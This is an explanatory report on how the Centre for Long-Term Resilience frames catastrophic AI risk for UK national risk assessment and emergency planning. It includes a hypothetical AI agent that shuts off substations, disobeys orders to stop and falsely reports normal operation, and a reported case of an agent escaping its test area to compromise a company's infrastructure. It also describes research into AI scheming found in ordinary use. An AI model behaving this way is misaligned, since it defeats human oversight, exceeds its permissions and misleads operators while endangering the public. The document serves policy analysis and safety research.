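# How the Centre for Long-Term Resilience presents extreme AI risks to the UK government as resilience and national security

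## What is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and how does the UK assess national risks?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is an independent British think tank that advises policymakers on extreme risks. It uses this term for high-impact threats with global reach, such as engineered pandemics or major accidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). Its office is in Whitehall, the part of London where many central government departments are headquartered.

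British officials use "resilience" to mean the ability to anticipate, prevent, prepare for, respond to and recover from shocks. They apply the term to floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks, and run a standing system for ranking such events and deciding who plans for them. CLTR wants that system to deal with catastrophic risks as well, including those from AI.

### Founding, aims and money

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther left senior Whitehall jobs in November 2019 to found the think tank, according to Prospect's *The woman preparing the UK for extreme risks* (2022). They first called it Alpenglow. Covid-19 reached Britain soon afterwards. Dannreuther told the magazine that people had often known little about extreme risks before the pandemic, which gave many more of them personal experience of one.

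Both founders had been generalists in government. Mercer, a lawyer, was head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, where he also worked as a policy adviser and speechwriter in the Secretary of State's office, according to a profile by CSER, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, according to her CSER profile. The Cabinet Office coordinates the rest of government and runs the national risk assessment, whose methods CLTR would try to change.

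CLTR works on AI, biosecurity and how governments manage risk generally. The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes CLTR's staff as giving expert advice, testing policy decisions by arguing against them, running workshops and helping to place specialists inside government. In Prospect, Dannreuther distinguished between three kinds of AI risk: accidents, deliberate misuse and structural harm. By structural harm she meant that somebody could use AI to make a set of values, or a way of running the world, more or less irreversible.

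The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, credits its ideas to the academic study of global catastrophic and existential risk, private-sector risk management, and policy work on technology governance, civil service reform and health security. It also credits "some of the ideas" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In particular, it cites the movement's preference for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. Another influence it names is social justice, especially concern for the victims of events like Covid-19.

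CLTR's largest early funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker with a strong interest in existential risk. According to the EA Forum, by June 2022 the fund had given CLTR over $2.8 million and the EA Infrastructure Fund had given $100,000. CLTR's 2022 annual report also lists $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation and over £1 million from an unnamed private foundation that mainly backs impact investing, social responsibility and grants for low- and middle-income countries. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended CLTR to donors in August 2023. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work, reportedly granted it £4 million in October 2024.

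### What counts as an extreme risk

CLTR's term "extreme risks" covers two narrower categories from academic work. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very serious harm to people across the world. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would most likely recover. An official can therefore agree that extreme risks deserve attention without taking a view on human extinction.

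The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's examples of extreme risks are natural or AI-engineered pandemics, the handover of important decisions to AI, AI-driven threats to democracies, and major accidents from AI in critical national infrastructure, the systems the country depends on, such as power and water. Nuclear weapon use and extreme climate impacts also meet its definition, though it does not currently work on them. It compares resilience against all these risks to an insurance policy, and argues that fairly small and cheap changes would add a good deal of resilience.

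A House of Lords select committee noted in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that "extreme risk" had no single accepted definition. It defined the term as a high-impact event that would cause widespread damage to British society and compromise the government's strategic objectives, with effects that may be global, national or regional. A week-long national blackout would meet this definition but might not meet CLTR's, which requires global reach.

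### How the government scores a risk

The government's main tool for assessing national risks is the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and its interests overseas. Officials choose the risks after consulting departments, government scientists and outside experts. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk is owned by a lead government department, the one that deals with the subject day to day. For example, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero leads on a national power outage.

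The owner first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. According to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this should be a "challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk", supported by intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. Under the guidance, every department describes this kind of scenario because nobody could compare two risks if one department described the best case and another the worst. For river flooding, the current scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

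Next the owner estimates how likely that scenario is to happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because such threats change faster. For accidents and hazards, departments rely on data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious acts, analysts weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then convert the result into a percentage so that a terrorist attack and a heatwave can go on the same chart.

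The owner then scores impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. According to the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), each dimension gets a score from 0 to 5, and assessors combine these into an overall score. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) adds that the most severe consequences have the most influence on the result. Panels of outside and government experts, each with an independent chair, then challenge the assessment.

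The table below combines the likelihood bands and impact labels in the 2026 guide with the thresholds for deaths and cost in the 2025 register. Likelihood and impact are separate scores, so a risk can score 2 on one and 5 on the other.

| Score | Likelihood in the period | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
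| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

For example, the 2026 scenario for a future pandemic assumes an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half the population. It scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

The scale stops at 5, which matters for the risks CLTR cares about because an event that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 20 million would get the same score for deaths. "Catastrophic" in the register begins at about a thousand British deaths, far below what researchers on global catastrophic risk mean by the word. Assessors also concentrate on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad, so most of the damage from a worldwide disaster is left out of the score.

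The short time window also lowers the likelihood score. Toby Ord, an Oxford academic who co-wrote CLTR's 2021 report *Future Proof*, puts the chance that something wipes out humanity within a century at one in six, according to Prospect. If that risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be roughly 0.9% in any five-year period, which earns a likelihood score of 2, the second-lowest. The chart can show such a risk as high impact and low likelihood, but the two scores don't distinguish the end of humanity from a severe national emergency.

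The House of Lords committee found in 2021 that the assessment had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks" and neglected how one failure can set off others. Its members had read a restricted version of the NSRA, so the finding carries more weight than most outside criticism. Departments have since begun updating risks on a rolling basis, and the Cabinet Office is reviewing the method so that a risk can have several scenarios. It plans to start applying the review's lessons in 2027.

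### The public version

The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version of the classified NSRA. The 2023 edition was the first to draw directly on the NSRA, according to Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister (Dowden (2023), in *Foreword*). The government withholds details for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. It also merges some of the most sensitive risks into groups and plots only their average position, so readers cannot work out each risk's score.

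The current edition, published on 14 July 2026, contains 95 entries: 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The list is deliberately incomplete. Officials want a representative range of emergencies because many different causes lead to the same consequences, such as mass casualties, contaminated sites and loss of power. A department that has prepared for those consequences is also partly prepared for a disaster that nobody thought to list.

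### Acute and chronic risks

The register covers acute risks, meaning discrete events that may need an emergency response. Chronic risks, such as climate change or the spread of drug-resistant infections, are continuing pressures that wear down the economy, security or way of life. Until 2020 the register included both kinds. The government dropped chronic risks from the 2022 NSRA and then from the 2023 register.

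The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) justifies separating chronic from acute risks on the practical ground that governments tend to address chronic risks by changing policy or strategy, and acute ones with emergency services and crisis plans. Chronic risks are also harder to assess by likelihood. It makes sense to ask how likely a dam is to collapse in the next five years, but much less sense to ask how likely climate change is to occur in that time, since it is already happening and affects almost everything else.

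The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science therefore built a separate method, which relies on literature reviews, workshops about possible futures and maps of how risks affect one another. In July 2025 they published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks, including "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence", under seven themes. Each entry describes a risk's current state and where it might lead, but does not place it on the likelihood and impact chart.

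Chronic risks can make acute ones more likely or more severe, and the UK Government's 2026 guide requires the owners of acute risks to show how chronic pressures, including AI, affect the events they assess.

### What a place in the system brings

Each risk in the NSRA has a lead department, which must make sure that arrangements exist for planning, response and recovery. Central officials combine the common consequences of all the scenarios into a set of planning assumptions. An older Cabinet Office page, *Risk assessment*, describes these as a confidential list of the greatest scale, duration and impact that planners could reasonably expect. The government then checks its capabilities against these assumptions. In 2026 that check covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team was assigned to challenge the findings. Local resilience forums, which bring together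 emergency services, councils and health providers, use the same assessment for their own plans.

Risks rated catastrophic get extra planning and oversight. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) reported that the Cabinet Office had written an internal operational plan for each of them, with indicative thresholds for when the centre of government should take over from the lead department. The Cabinet Office also co-chairs boards for some of these risks, and the boards can refer problems to a committee of ministers. A risk whose impact score rises substantially becomes a priority for national exercises. Exercise Pegasus, a national exercise in autumn 2025, tested the pandemic plans of all four UK nations.

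None of this guarantees funding, new laws or real readiness. The House of Lords committee pointed out that pandemics had ranked in the top tier of national security risks for a decade before Covid-19, yet the country was still unprepared. This was partly because the government had planned for an influenza-like illness and assumed that those plans would largely work for other respiratory diseases. The committee also found that governments have little incentive to spend on disasters that may never happen, even though prevention costs much less than response.

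It can also be unclear who is responsible for a risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has asked the government to name, in the register, the department or team responsible for each risk, especially where a risk cuts across several departments. Ministers promised that by the end of 2025 they would publish a statement of what they expect from lead departments. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office gave a new date of autumn 2026.

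Officials spend less time on chronic risks. The boards, operational plans and exercises are all for emergencies. The UK Government lists remedies in its analysis of chronic risks, but warns that these are examples which "may not represent current government policy".

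## How does CLTR restate catastrophic AI risk in the terms of national risk management?

CLTR set out its approach most fully in June 2021, as Britain was coming out of the pandemic and the Treasury was preparing to set departments' budgets. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) listed actions for the government to take within twelve months on AI, biological threats, risk management and research, and gave the cost of many of them.

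### Extinction becomes "extreme risk"

Like most researchers on existential risk, the authors start by arguing that the first atomic bomb brought humanity to the point where it might be able to destroy itself, and that new technology keeps adding to the danger. They cite Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe in the next century, but they put this figure and the definition of existential risk in a box in the introduction. They never use the word "existential" in the executive summary, which may be all a busy minister reads.

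Ord argued more bluntly for much the same reforms in *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to the House of Lords committee on risk planning, on the ground that an existential catastrophe would destroy the country's present and its future. He also broke the one-in-six figure down by cause. The largest part was unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not share human objectives and values, which he put at about one in ten over the century, a figure that does not appear in *Future Proof*. He put engineered pandemics at one in thirty and nuclear war at one in a thousand, and called all of these rough personal estimates.

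CLTR stresses Covid-19, which it says cost over £300 billion in 2020 alone. The number comes from official forecasts of the government's deficit for the financial year, which rose from £55 billion in March 2020 to £394 billion in November. The increase leaves out most of the harm to people's lives, but it is the kind of cost that the Treasury has to deal with.

A reader can accept this argument without any view on extinction. The main proposal on risk management would cost £8.3 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a £339 billion loss by about 1 in 40,000. Ord and colleagues do not make this calculation or estimate how far any of their proposals would reduce a risk. Their claim that preparation would save hundreds of billions of pounds depends on the loss being so much larger than the cost.

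CLTR calls its package of actions an insurance policy. The comparison is loose, since insurance pays out after a loss, while most of these actions would prevent or limit one. CLTR also argues that the government should act while people still remember the pandemic, because public willingness to prepare fades, like immunity after an infection.

### Ratings and prices

The paper rates the government's attention to each subject on a traffic-light scale. Green means policy already covers the subject extensively, amber means limited attention, and red means almost complete neglect.

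| Subject | Rating | Example of a recommended action | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Amber/red | Make one body responsible for preparing for all biological threats | £1 million |
| AI | Amber | Track progress in AI research and its effects on society | £600,000 |
| Risk management | Amber | Appoint a Chief Risk Officer, set up three lines of defence and improve the NSRA | £8.3 million |
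| Research | Green/amber | Give free computing power to AI safety and other socially useful projects | £35 million |

The colours measure how neglected a risk is, not how dangerous it is, so an amber rating for AI only requires showing that few people in government are working on its risks. Biosecurity gets a worse rating than AI, although Ord thinks unaligned AI is about three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe.

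The three lines of defence follow a model that CLTR describes as standard practice in industry. Units of two to six civil servants would manage extreme risks day to day inside the relevant departments. Above them, a Chief Risk Officer would run a new Office of Risk Management, with powers to assign risks to ministers and hold them to account for their plans. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute, accountable to Parliament, would audit both. CLTR says the problem is more a lack of accountability than of coordination, because long-term risks lose out to urgent matters when no single person is responsible for them.

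Ord breaks down what appears to be the same total, £8.26 million. The three lines would take £4.12 million of it, and the AI unit, with three staff, would cost £260,000. The other £4.14 million would pay for first projects, including £570,000 for tracking AI progress. *Future Proof* lists that project separately at £600,000, so it seems to count some spending twice. A safety authority for military software costs £538,000 a year in Ord's evidence but £5 million in *Future Proof*. All these sums are tiny by government standards, but they are only rough guides.

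Some of the proposals are much more ambitious than others. Ord and colleagues want Britain to build an alliance for a Treaty on the Risks to the Future of Humanity. They also want to change the discount rate, the 3.5% a year by which the Treasury marks down future costs and benefits when it appraises a project. Part of that rate reflects a simple preference for having things sooner, and they would set this part to zero, which would write a moral claim about future generations into Treasury guidance.

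### Two ways of sorting AI risks

Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge, Markus Anderljung of Oxford and Jade Leung, who worked at OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board, wrote the AI chapter of *Future Proof*. They divide the risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks, the same three kinds that Dannreuther later described in Prospect. Misuse includes making fake videos to disrupt politics. Accidents are harms caused by a system behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car crashing because it misreads its surroundings. Structural risks include sudden mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies and states.

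Human-level AI comes after these three. The chapter cites a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median estimate for its arrival was 2040, and adds that such a system would be an extreme risk if it did not share human objectives and values. Under the chapter's definition, the end of human control would then be an accident, as a car crash is, because the system would be doing something its makers did not intend.

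Most of the AI recommendations deal with nearer-term problems. Besides tracking progress, the government should recruit specialists, stress-test its systems and keep AI out of nuclear command and control. It should also change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which the chapter calls so demanding that no system in development could meet it. A separate chapter on research funding covers research on alignment, or how to train AI systems to learn what people want from them, but gives no cost for it.

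In August 2023 CLTR published a different scheme with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) sorted risks by the stage of an AI system's life at which they arise: design, training and testing; immediate use; and the gradual spread of AI through society. They acknowledged the growing public interest in existential risk, but thought that AI risks "often can be more constructively categorised" in other ways.

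Misalignment belongs to the first stage in this scheme, along with data privacy, security flaws and energy use. According to the paper, nobody has a method for ensuring that an AI system will follow its designer's exact intentions. Its hypothetical example is a medical system that looks for drugs to prevent cancer and picks ones that kill healthy cells as well as cancerous ones. The second stage includes accidents and malicious uses, such as using a drug-discovery model to design toxins. The third stage includes unemployment, discrimination, disinformation, arms races and the concentration of wealth.

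Sorting risks by stage can help officials decide when to step in and with whom. For instance, developers can report on a model before release, and CLTR asks the government to consider licensing developers or making them liable for harm. It also wants "red lines" against using autonomous agents in critical infrastructure such as power supply. But CLTR chose not to measure the risks against one another, so a department using the framework might still not know whether misalignment deserves more effort than data privacy.

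### Does the wording matter to officials?

There is a little evidence that it does. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020. All worked on AI or biotechnology policy, for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission, companies or civil society groups.

One interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and that officials who handle risk would find it "too far out", and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as closer to ideas officials already have. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that in a few years people could mention existential risk to a four-star general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". An expert on health security said that when a health ministry asks a finance ministry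 for money for "preparedness", the finance officials want to know what the word means and what return they will get, and there is no standard answer. CLTR tries to provide one with its price lists and its comparison with the cost of Covid-19.

Small changes of wording can also affect funding directly. One interviewee helped a senior congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which committed a significant sum to ethics research. The member of Congress the aide worked for did not really care about the issue or understand it.

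Nathan and Hyams put these points under "Influence", one of four themes they drew from the interviews. They found their interviewees through contacts and referrals, and do not claim that the results hold for policymakers in general. The remark about scaring leaders is one person's opinion of how other people would react. Nobody ran the much better test of showing the same officials two versions of a proposal and comparing their responses.

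They also think careful wording helps mainly when busy people have overlooked a subject, and is less likely to help when the obstacle is economic or military competition, or electoral pressure. Overcoming those obstacles probably requires wider public support, and they think the blunter language of global catastrophe may be more useful for winning it. AI policy has both kinds of problem. Few officials were working on AI safety in 2021, which better wording might help to change, but Janjeva and colleagues also describe companies and states that take bigger risks because they fear a rival will move first.

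### AI in the National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) helps show how far CLTR's restatement has progressed. It treats AI as a chronic risk and so gives it no entry of its own. The foreword describes AI as a technology that brings opportunities and "also a number of risks".

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR)'s *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) listed AI first among ten areas for improvement. CLTR objected, in the register's own terms, that it lacked acute AI risks such as AI's potential to worsen accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation. The response did not mention loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct them.

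The next edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), did not address the objection. It has 89 risks under nine themes, and none is an AI risk. Its table of changes since 2023 covers subjects such as wildfires, gas supplies and African swine fever. AI got its own entry in July 2025 in the separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

In February 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, but he did not commit to adding loss of control. He pointed instead to an AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that does include it.

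The July 2026 edition added seven risks, including a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a failure of digital resilience, two threats to data infrastructure and interference in democracy, according to Defence Online (2026). The UK Government's guide to the edition notes that AI can automate cyber attacks and make them faster and easier to launch, but AI itself remains a chronic risk. That month, the Cabinet Office likewise listed AI among longer-term challenges to the economy, jobs and social trust.

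The register now describes AI as something that makes other emergencies worse. This partly meets CLTR's 2023 request, which gave cyberattacks and disinformation as two of its three examples. The register still has no entry for an AI system that escapes human control.

### How well does existential risk fit the matrix?

Even with an entry, the scoring would cause problems. In a hypothetical case, officials might have to compare two disasters over the next five years.

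| | AI disaster | Dam collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in five years | 0.1% | 5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 million | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths (chance × deaths) | 10,000 | 100 |
| Likelihood score | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Score for deaths | 5 | 5 |

The AI disaster has a hundred times the expected deaths of the dam collapse but ranks lower on the chart. Both get the top score for deaths, so on that measure only likelihood separates them. The dam collapse's 5% chance lies on the boundary between likelihood scores 3 and 4, well above the AI disaster's score of 1. Deaths are only part of the impact score, so the dam collapse might get a 4 for impact overall. The AI disaster would then score only one point higher on impact, despite causing 5,000 times as many deaths.

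The cause is the cut-off at the top of the scale. Up to that point, the upper limit of each band for deaths is about five times that of the band below. If the bands continued this way, 2,000 deaths would still score 5, but 10 million would score 10.

This matters less because officials look at more than a risk's position on the chart. The UK Government lists a national power outage among the most significant risks, while describing it as low in likelihood and catastrophic in impact. An AI disaster with an impact score of 5 would also qualify for the extra planning that all catastrophic risks receive. But the matrix can't show that one catastrophic risk deserves far more effort than another.

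Ord and colleagues make a different complaint, that the NSRA tends to leave out low-probability risks altogether. An older set of rules, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, generally required evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. In another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the minimum for natural hazards and accidents was 1 in 20,000. Ord's estimate of one in ten for unaligned AI comes to roughly 1 in 1,000 a year if the risk is even across the century, which is above both minimums. The evidence requirement is harder to meet, because officials want data, intelligence or a precedent, and Ord offers a personal estimate of something that has never happened.

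The reasonable worst-case scenario is a further obstacle. Under the 2026 guide, departments leave out "highly unlikely extremes" before they score anything, so they would not score human extinction. A department that wrote an AI scenario would probably choose a large cyberattack or the failure of an important system.

### CLTR's remedies

CLTR has proposed several changes to the method, and the most useful for AI is a vulnerability assessment. It wants officials to examine, alongside likelihood, how well existing safeguards work, what crisis plans exist and how fast the event would unfold. Officials can assess these factors without estimating a probability. For example, they can find out whether anyone would be able to shut a system down even if they have no idea how likely loss of control is.

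It also asked the government to assess chronic risks over 15 to 25 years. A longer period gives slow-moving dangers time to show up, and it would better capture AI risk if that risk grows as the technology improves. But it would not correct the ranking in the invented example. Over 25 years, at constant rates, the chance of the AI disaster rises to about 0.5% and the chance of the dam collapse to about 23%. The dam collapse would still rank higher, with a score of 4 against 2 for the AI disaster.

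The third change is to study risks that occur together or trigger one another. CLTR's example combines an attack on a NATO member with cyberattacks on the electricity and telecommunications networks and the release of a biological agent in London. Studying risks together could capture an AI failure that spreads from one essential service to the next, which separate entries would miss. Neither the 2023 response nor *Future Proof* asks for impact bands above 5, which would most directly address the problem in the example.

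A deeper objection, which no change to the scoring would remove, is that resilience includes responding to a shock and recovering from it, and after human extinction nobody is left to do either. Ord accepts this, writing that the UK would "by definition be unable to recover" from an existential catastrophe. That leaves only anticipation, prevention and preparation, which must all happen beforehand. Some of CLTR's recommendations are of this kind, including alignment research, keeping AI out of nuclear command and possibly licensing developers. Emergency plans can help with AI disasters that people survive, or with the early stages of a worse one while it can still be stopped.

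## What has CLTR asked the government to do about AI emergencies and loss of control?

In 2021 CLTR's AI proposals were mostly about recruiting specialists and tracking research. Since 2024 CLTR has paid more attention to how officials would find out that an AI system had gone wrong and what they could order others to do about it.

### Incident reporting

Authorities in aviation and medicine collect and investigate reports of failures. Britain had no effective equivalent for AI in 2024, when Tommy Shaffer Shane wrote *AI incident reporting* for CLTR. He noted that news outlets had recorded over 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, and argued that the government should not have to learn about new kinds of harm from the news.

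He found that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) lacked an up-to-date picture of four kinds of incident:

- failures of highly capable general-purpose models, such as discrimination or agents that pursue the wrong goals
- failures of the government's own AI, such as wrongly stopping somebody's benefits
- misuse, such as disinformation campaigns or the development of biological weapons
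- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people may trust deeply

Britain relies on existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors. Shaffer Shane thought some would collect incident reports but probably miss the new harms from the most advanced systems. If one model failed in a bank, a school and a hospital on the same day, three regulators might each see a single odd event. Many regulators also lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to oversee AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*.

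The paper made three recommendations. The government should start by reporting incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by extending the standard under which public bodies already publish details of their algorithms. DSIT should ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are. DSIT should also build its own capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

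DSIT could have begun all of this without a new law, and none of it would have required AI companies to report anything. Earlier that year, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had gone much further by asking for targeted legislation on how developers of the most capable systems assess, reduce and manage risks.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses mandatory reporting thresholds, voluntary channels and the reporting of near misses. If companies had to report only serious harm, officials would not hear about an agent that tried to get round a restriction and failed, which might be their earliest warning of loss of control.

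### Preparing for AI security incidents

By September 2025, CLTR wanted duties on companies. It timed *Preparing for AI security incidents* to coincide with the governing Labour Party's annual conference, and hoped to see the paper's 34 proposals in the government's long-delayed AI bill, according to TIME. An AI security incident is an event in which the misuse or failure of an AI system threatens serious harm to the public or national security, such as a terrorist attack made possible by AI or a failure that disrupts critical infrastructure.

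CLTR modelled the four objectives of its proposals on Britain's approach to biological security, as Nathan Gevao explains in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. Anticipation means that the government secures access to information about threats from the most advanced AI and uses it in risk assessments and scenarios, which would help provide the evidence the NSRA requires. Prevention means that government and companies both take proportionate measures against known threats. Preparation means regularly testing how the whole of society would respond to an emergency, with leading AI companies taking part. Response means giving the government strong legal powers to make those companies act fast.

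In a crisis, the government could direct AI companies' actions, restrict access to their models if necessary, and require them to hand over information. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. CLTR argues that current safeguards rely heavily on companies' voluntary commitments, which it calls "imperfect and fragile".

CLTR also wants a national AI Security Strategy like the UK's Biological Security Strategy, so that somebody is accountable for AI risks as a whole. The comparison means that officials who accept the need for a biological strategy have to justify not having one for AI.

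Shaffer Shane, by then CLTR's director of AI policy, told TIME that emergency preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". TIME summed up the approach as leaving the models alone and preparing for the consequences. That slightly overstates it, since the prevention objective still asks companies to manage risks, but the emphasis had clearly shifted since early 2024. Politics may explain much of the shift. TIME notes that under the second Trump administration, people increasingly see EU-style rules on individual models as hostile to American economic interests.

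Two months earlier, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND had also argued for comprehensive emergency response protocols in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. An EA Forum post, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, endorses CLTR's position because its author doubts that the world will reach human-level AI without a serious incident.

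### A hypothetical incident

Suppose a British electricity network company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs, and the agent runs on a model hosted abroad by an American developer. One evening the agent starts switching off substations. It carries on after staff tell it to stop, and reports that everything is normal. Hundreds of other British organisations use the same model.

| Task | Under existing powers | Under CLTR's proposals |
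|---|---|---|
| Finding out | The network company must tell its regulator about the disruption within 72 hours. The developer may have no duty to tell the government anything. | The developer must report a serious incident to the government. |
| Working out the cause | Officials ask the developer whether other customers face the same fault, and hope for an answer. | Officials can require an answer. |
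| Containing it | The network company disconnects its own agent. Officials ask the developer to protect everyone else, or ministers draft emergency regulations. | Ministers direct the developer to withdraw the faulty version. If that fails, they restrict British access to the model. |
| Working together | Officials and the developer may never have practised for this. | They have rehearsed something like it. |

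CLTR says the government lacks the powers it needs to intervene in a crisis. Shaffer Shane warned in TIME that officials might pull levers that are "not really attached to anything", because they would be relying on laws 20 or 50 years old. One of these is presumably the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but its powers are very broad. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, ministers can make temporary regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, provided the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. On paper, these regulations could include an order to an AI company.

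The claim is too strong, but the Act would still be poorly suited to this case. Ministers can use it only when an emergency has begun or is about to begin, so they cannot use it to get information in advance. They would also have to write the order that same evening, for a technology few of them understand. The government did not use these powers even during Covid-19.

A duty to report has its own weakness, because companies can only report what they have noticed. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. The agent was OpenAI's and, according to Fortune (2026), had been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised. By then somebody had already told the FBI. Hugging Face had itself detected and contained the agent. In the electricity example, too, the network company might well know before the developer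 did, so the government would also need reports from victims.

### Objections to emergency powers

The most obvious difficulty is that many leading AI companies are American. British ministers could give orders to a company's London office or stop it from serving British customers, but they would struggle to shut down a data centre in Virginia, and they could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. Their power is uncertain even within Britain. The MP Alex Sobel told the Commons in June 2026 that Britain lacks the sovereign capability to "pull the plug" if a dangerous AI takes over its data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), and he has proposed a last-resort shutdown power.

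CLTR can reply that the powers it proposes require fairly little from abroad. They cover information from companies that want to do business in Britain, and access to models by people in Britain. For this reason, TIME thought the approach might suit other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies. Developers also face similar duties elsewhere. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should report, and that the EU's code of practice lists it as a systemic risk. A developer that has already written a report for California could send the UK government a copy with little extra work.

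International arrangements might fill some of the gap. Chatham House argues that organisations can agree on crisis protocols without waiting for a treaty. It suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. These replies are convincing when the developer wants to help, as it probably would in the electricity example, but much less convincing for a hostile state or a downloaded model.

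Cutting off a model could also do serious damage. Hospitals might be among the hundreds of organisations using it, and officials would have only hours to decide whether withdrawing it suddenly would do more harm than the fault. CLTR's proposals put restriction last, after information and direction. Ministers would at least learn beforehand, through regular exercises, which services depend on which models.

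Another objection is that there may be no emergency to respond to. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrows a line from Hemingway in *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* to say that loss of control would probably come "gradually, and then suddenly". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also warns against treating loss of control as a binary event that one intervention can prevent. If a department slowly hands over its decisions to AI, there is no clear moment for a minister to use emergency powers. CLTR lists the handover of important decisions to AI as an extreme risk, but this looks like a chronic risk, and response powers are meant for acute ones.

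The likelihood of loss of control is also disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of loss of control only weakly plausible, and notes that oversight bodies have to divide limited resources between several risks. It warns against both overreaction and inaction, and recommends continued research. It also argues for analysing loss of control separately from misuse, whereas CLTR's term "AI security incident" covers both.

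CLTR's broad category makes sense for emergency response, because officials need the same information and the same ability to stop an AI agent that is shutting down substations, whether or not a hacker is directing it. The distinction matters more for prevention, since better security can keep out a hacker but does nothing about a model that pursues the wrong goal.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

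CLTR has tried to supply some of the missing evidence itself. In February 2026 it introduced a prototype Loss of Control Observatory, and later that year it published the first results in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI) paid for the prototype and the drafting of the paper through its Challenge Fund.

Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues goals that differ from what its developers or users intend. Most evidence of it comes from laboratory experiments, but models may behave differently if they detect a test, and some experiments practically invite bad behaviour. The researchers therefore looked for cases in ordinary use. They used conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X, as screenshots or links to the original chat.

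They first searched for posts that mentioned AI, included an image or chat link, and contained words suggesting either scheming or a reaction such as shock. This produced 3,391,950 posts from between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then removed the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read these posts and scored each from 0 to 9 on the strength of its evidence. A 5 meant that the post clearly showed misaligned or covert behaviour and that a mundane explanation was less plausible, though the evidence might be partial or the behaviour minor. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

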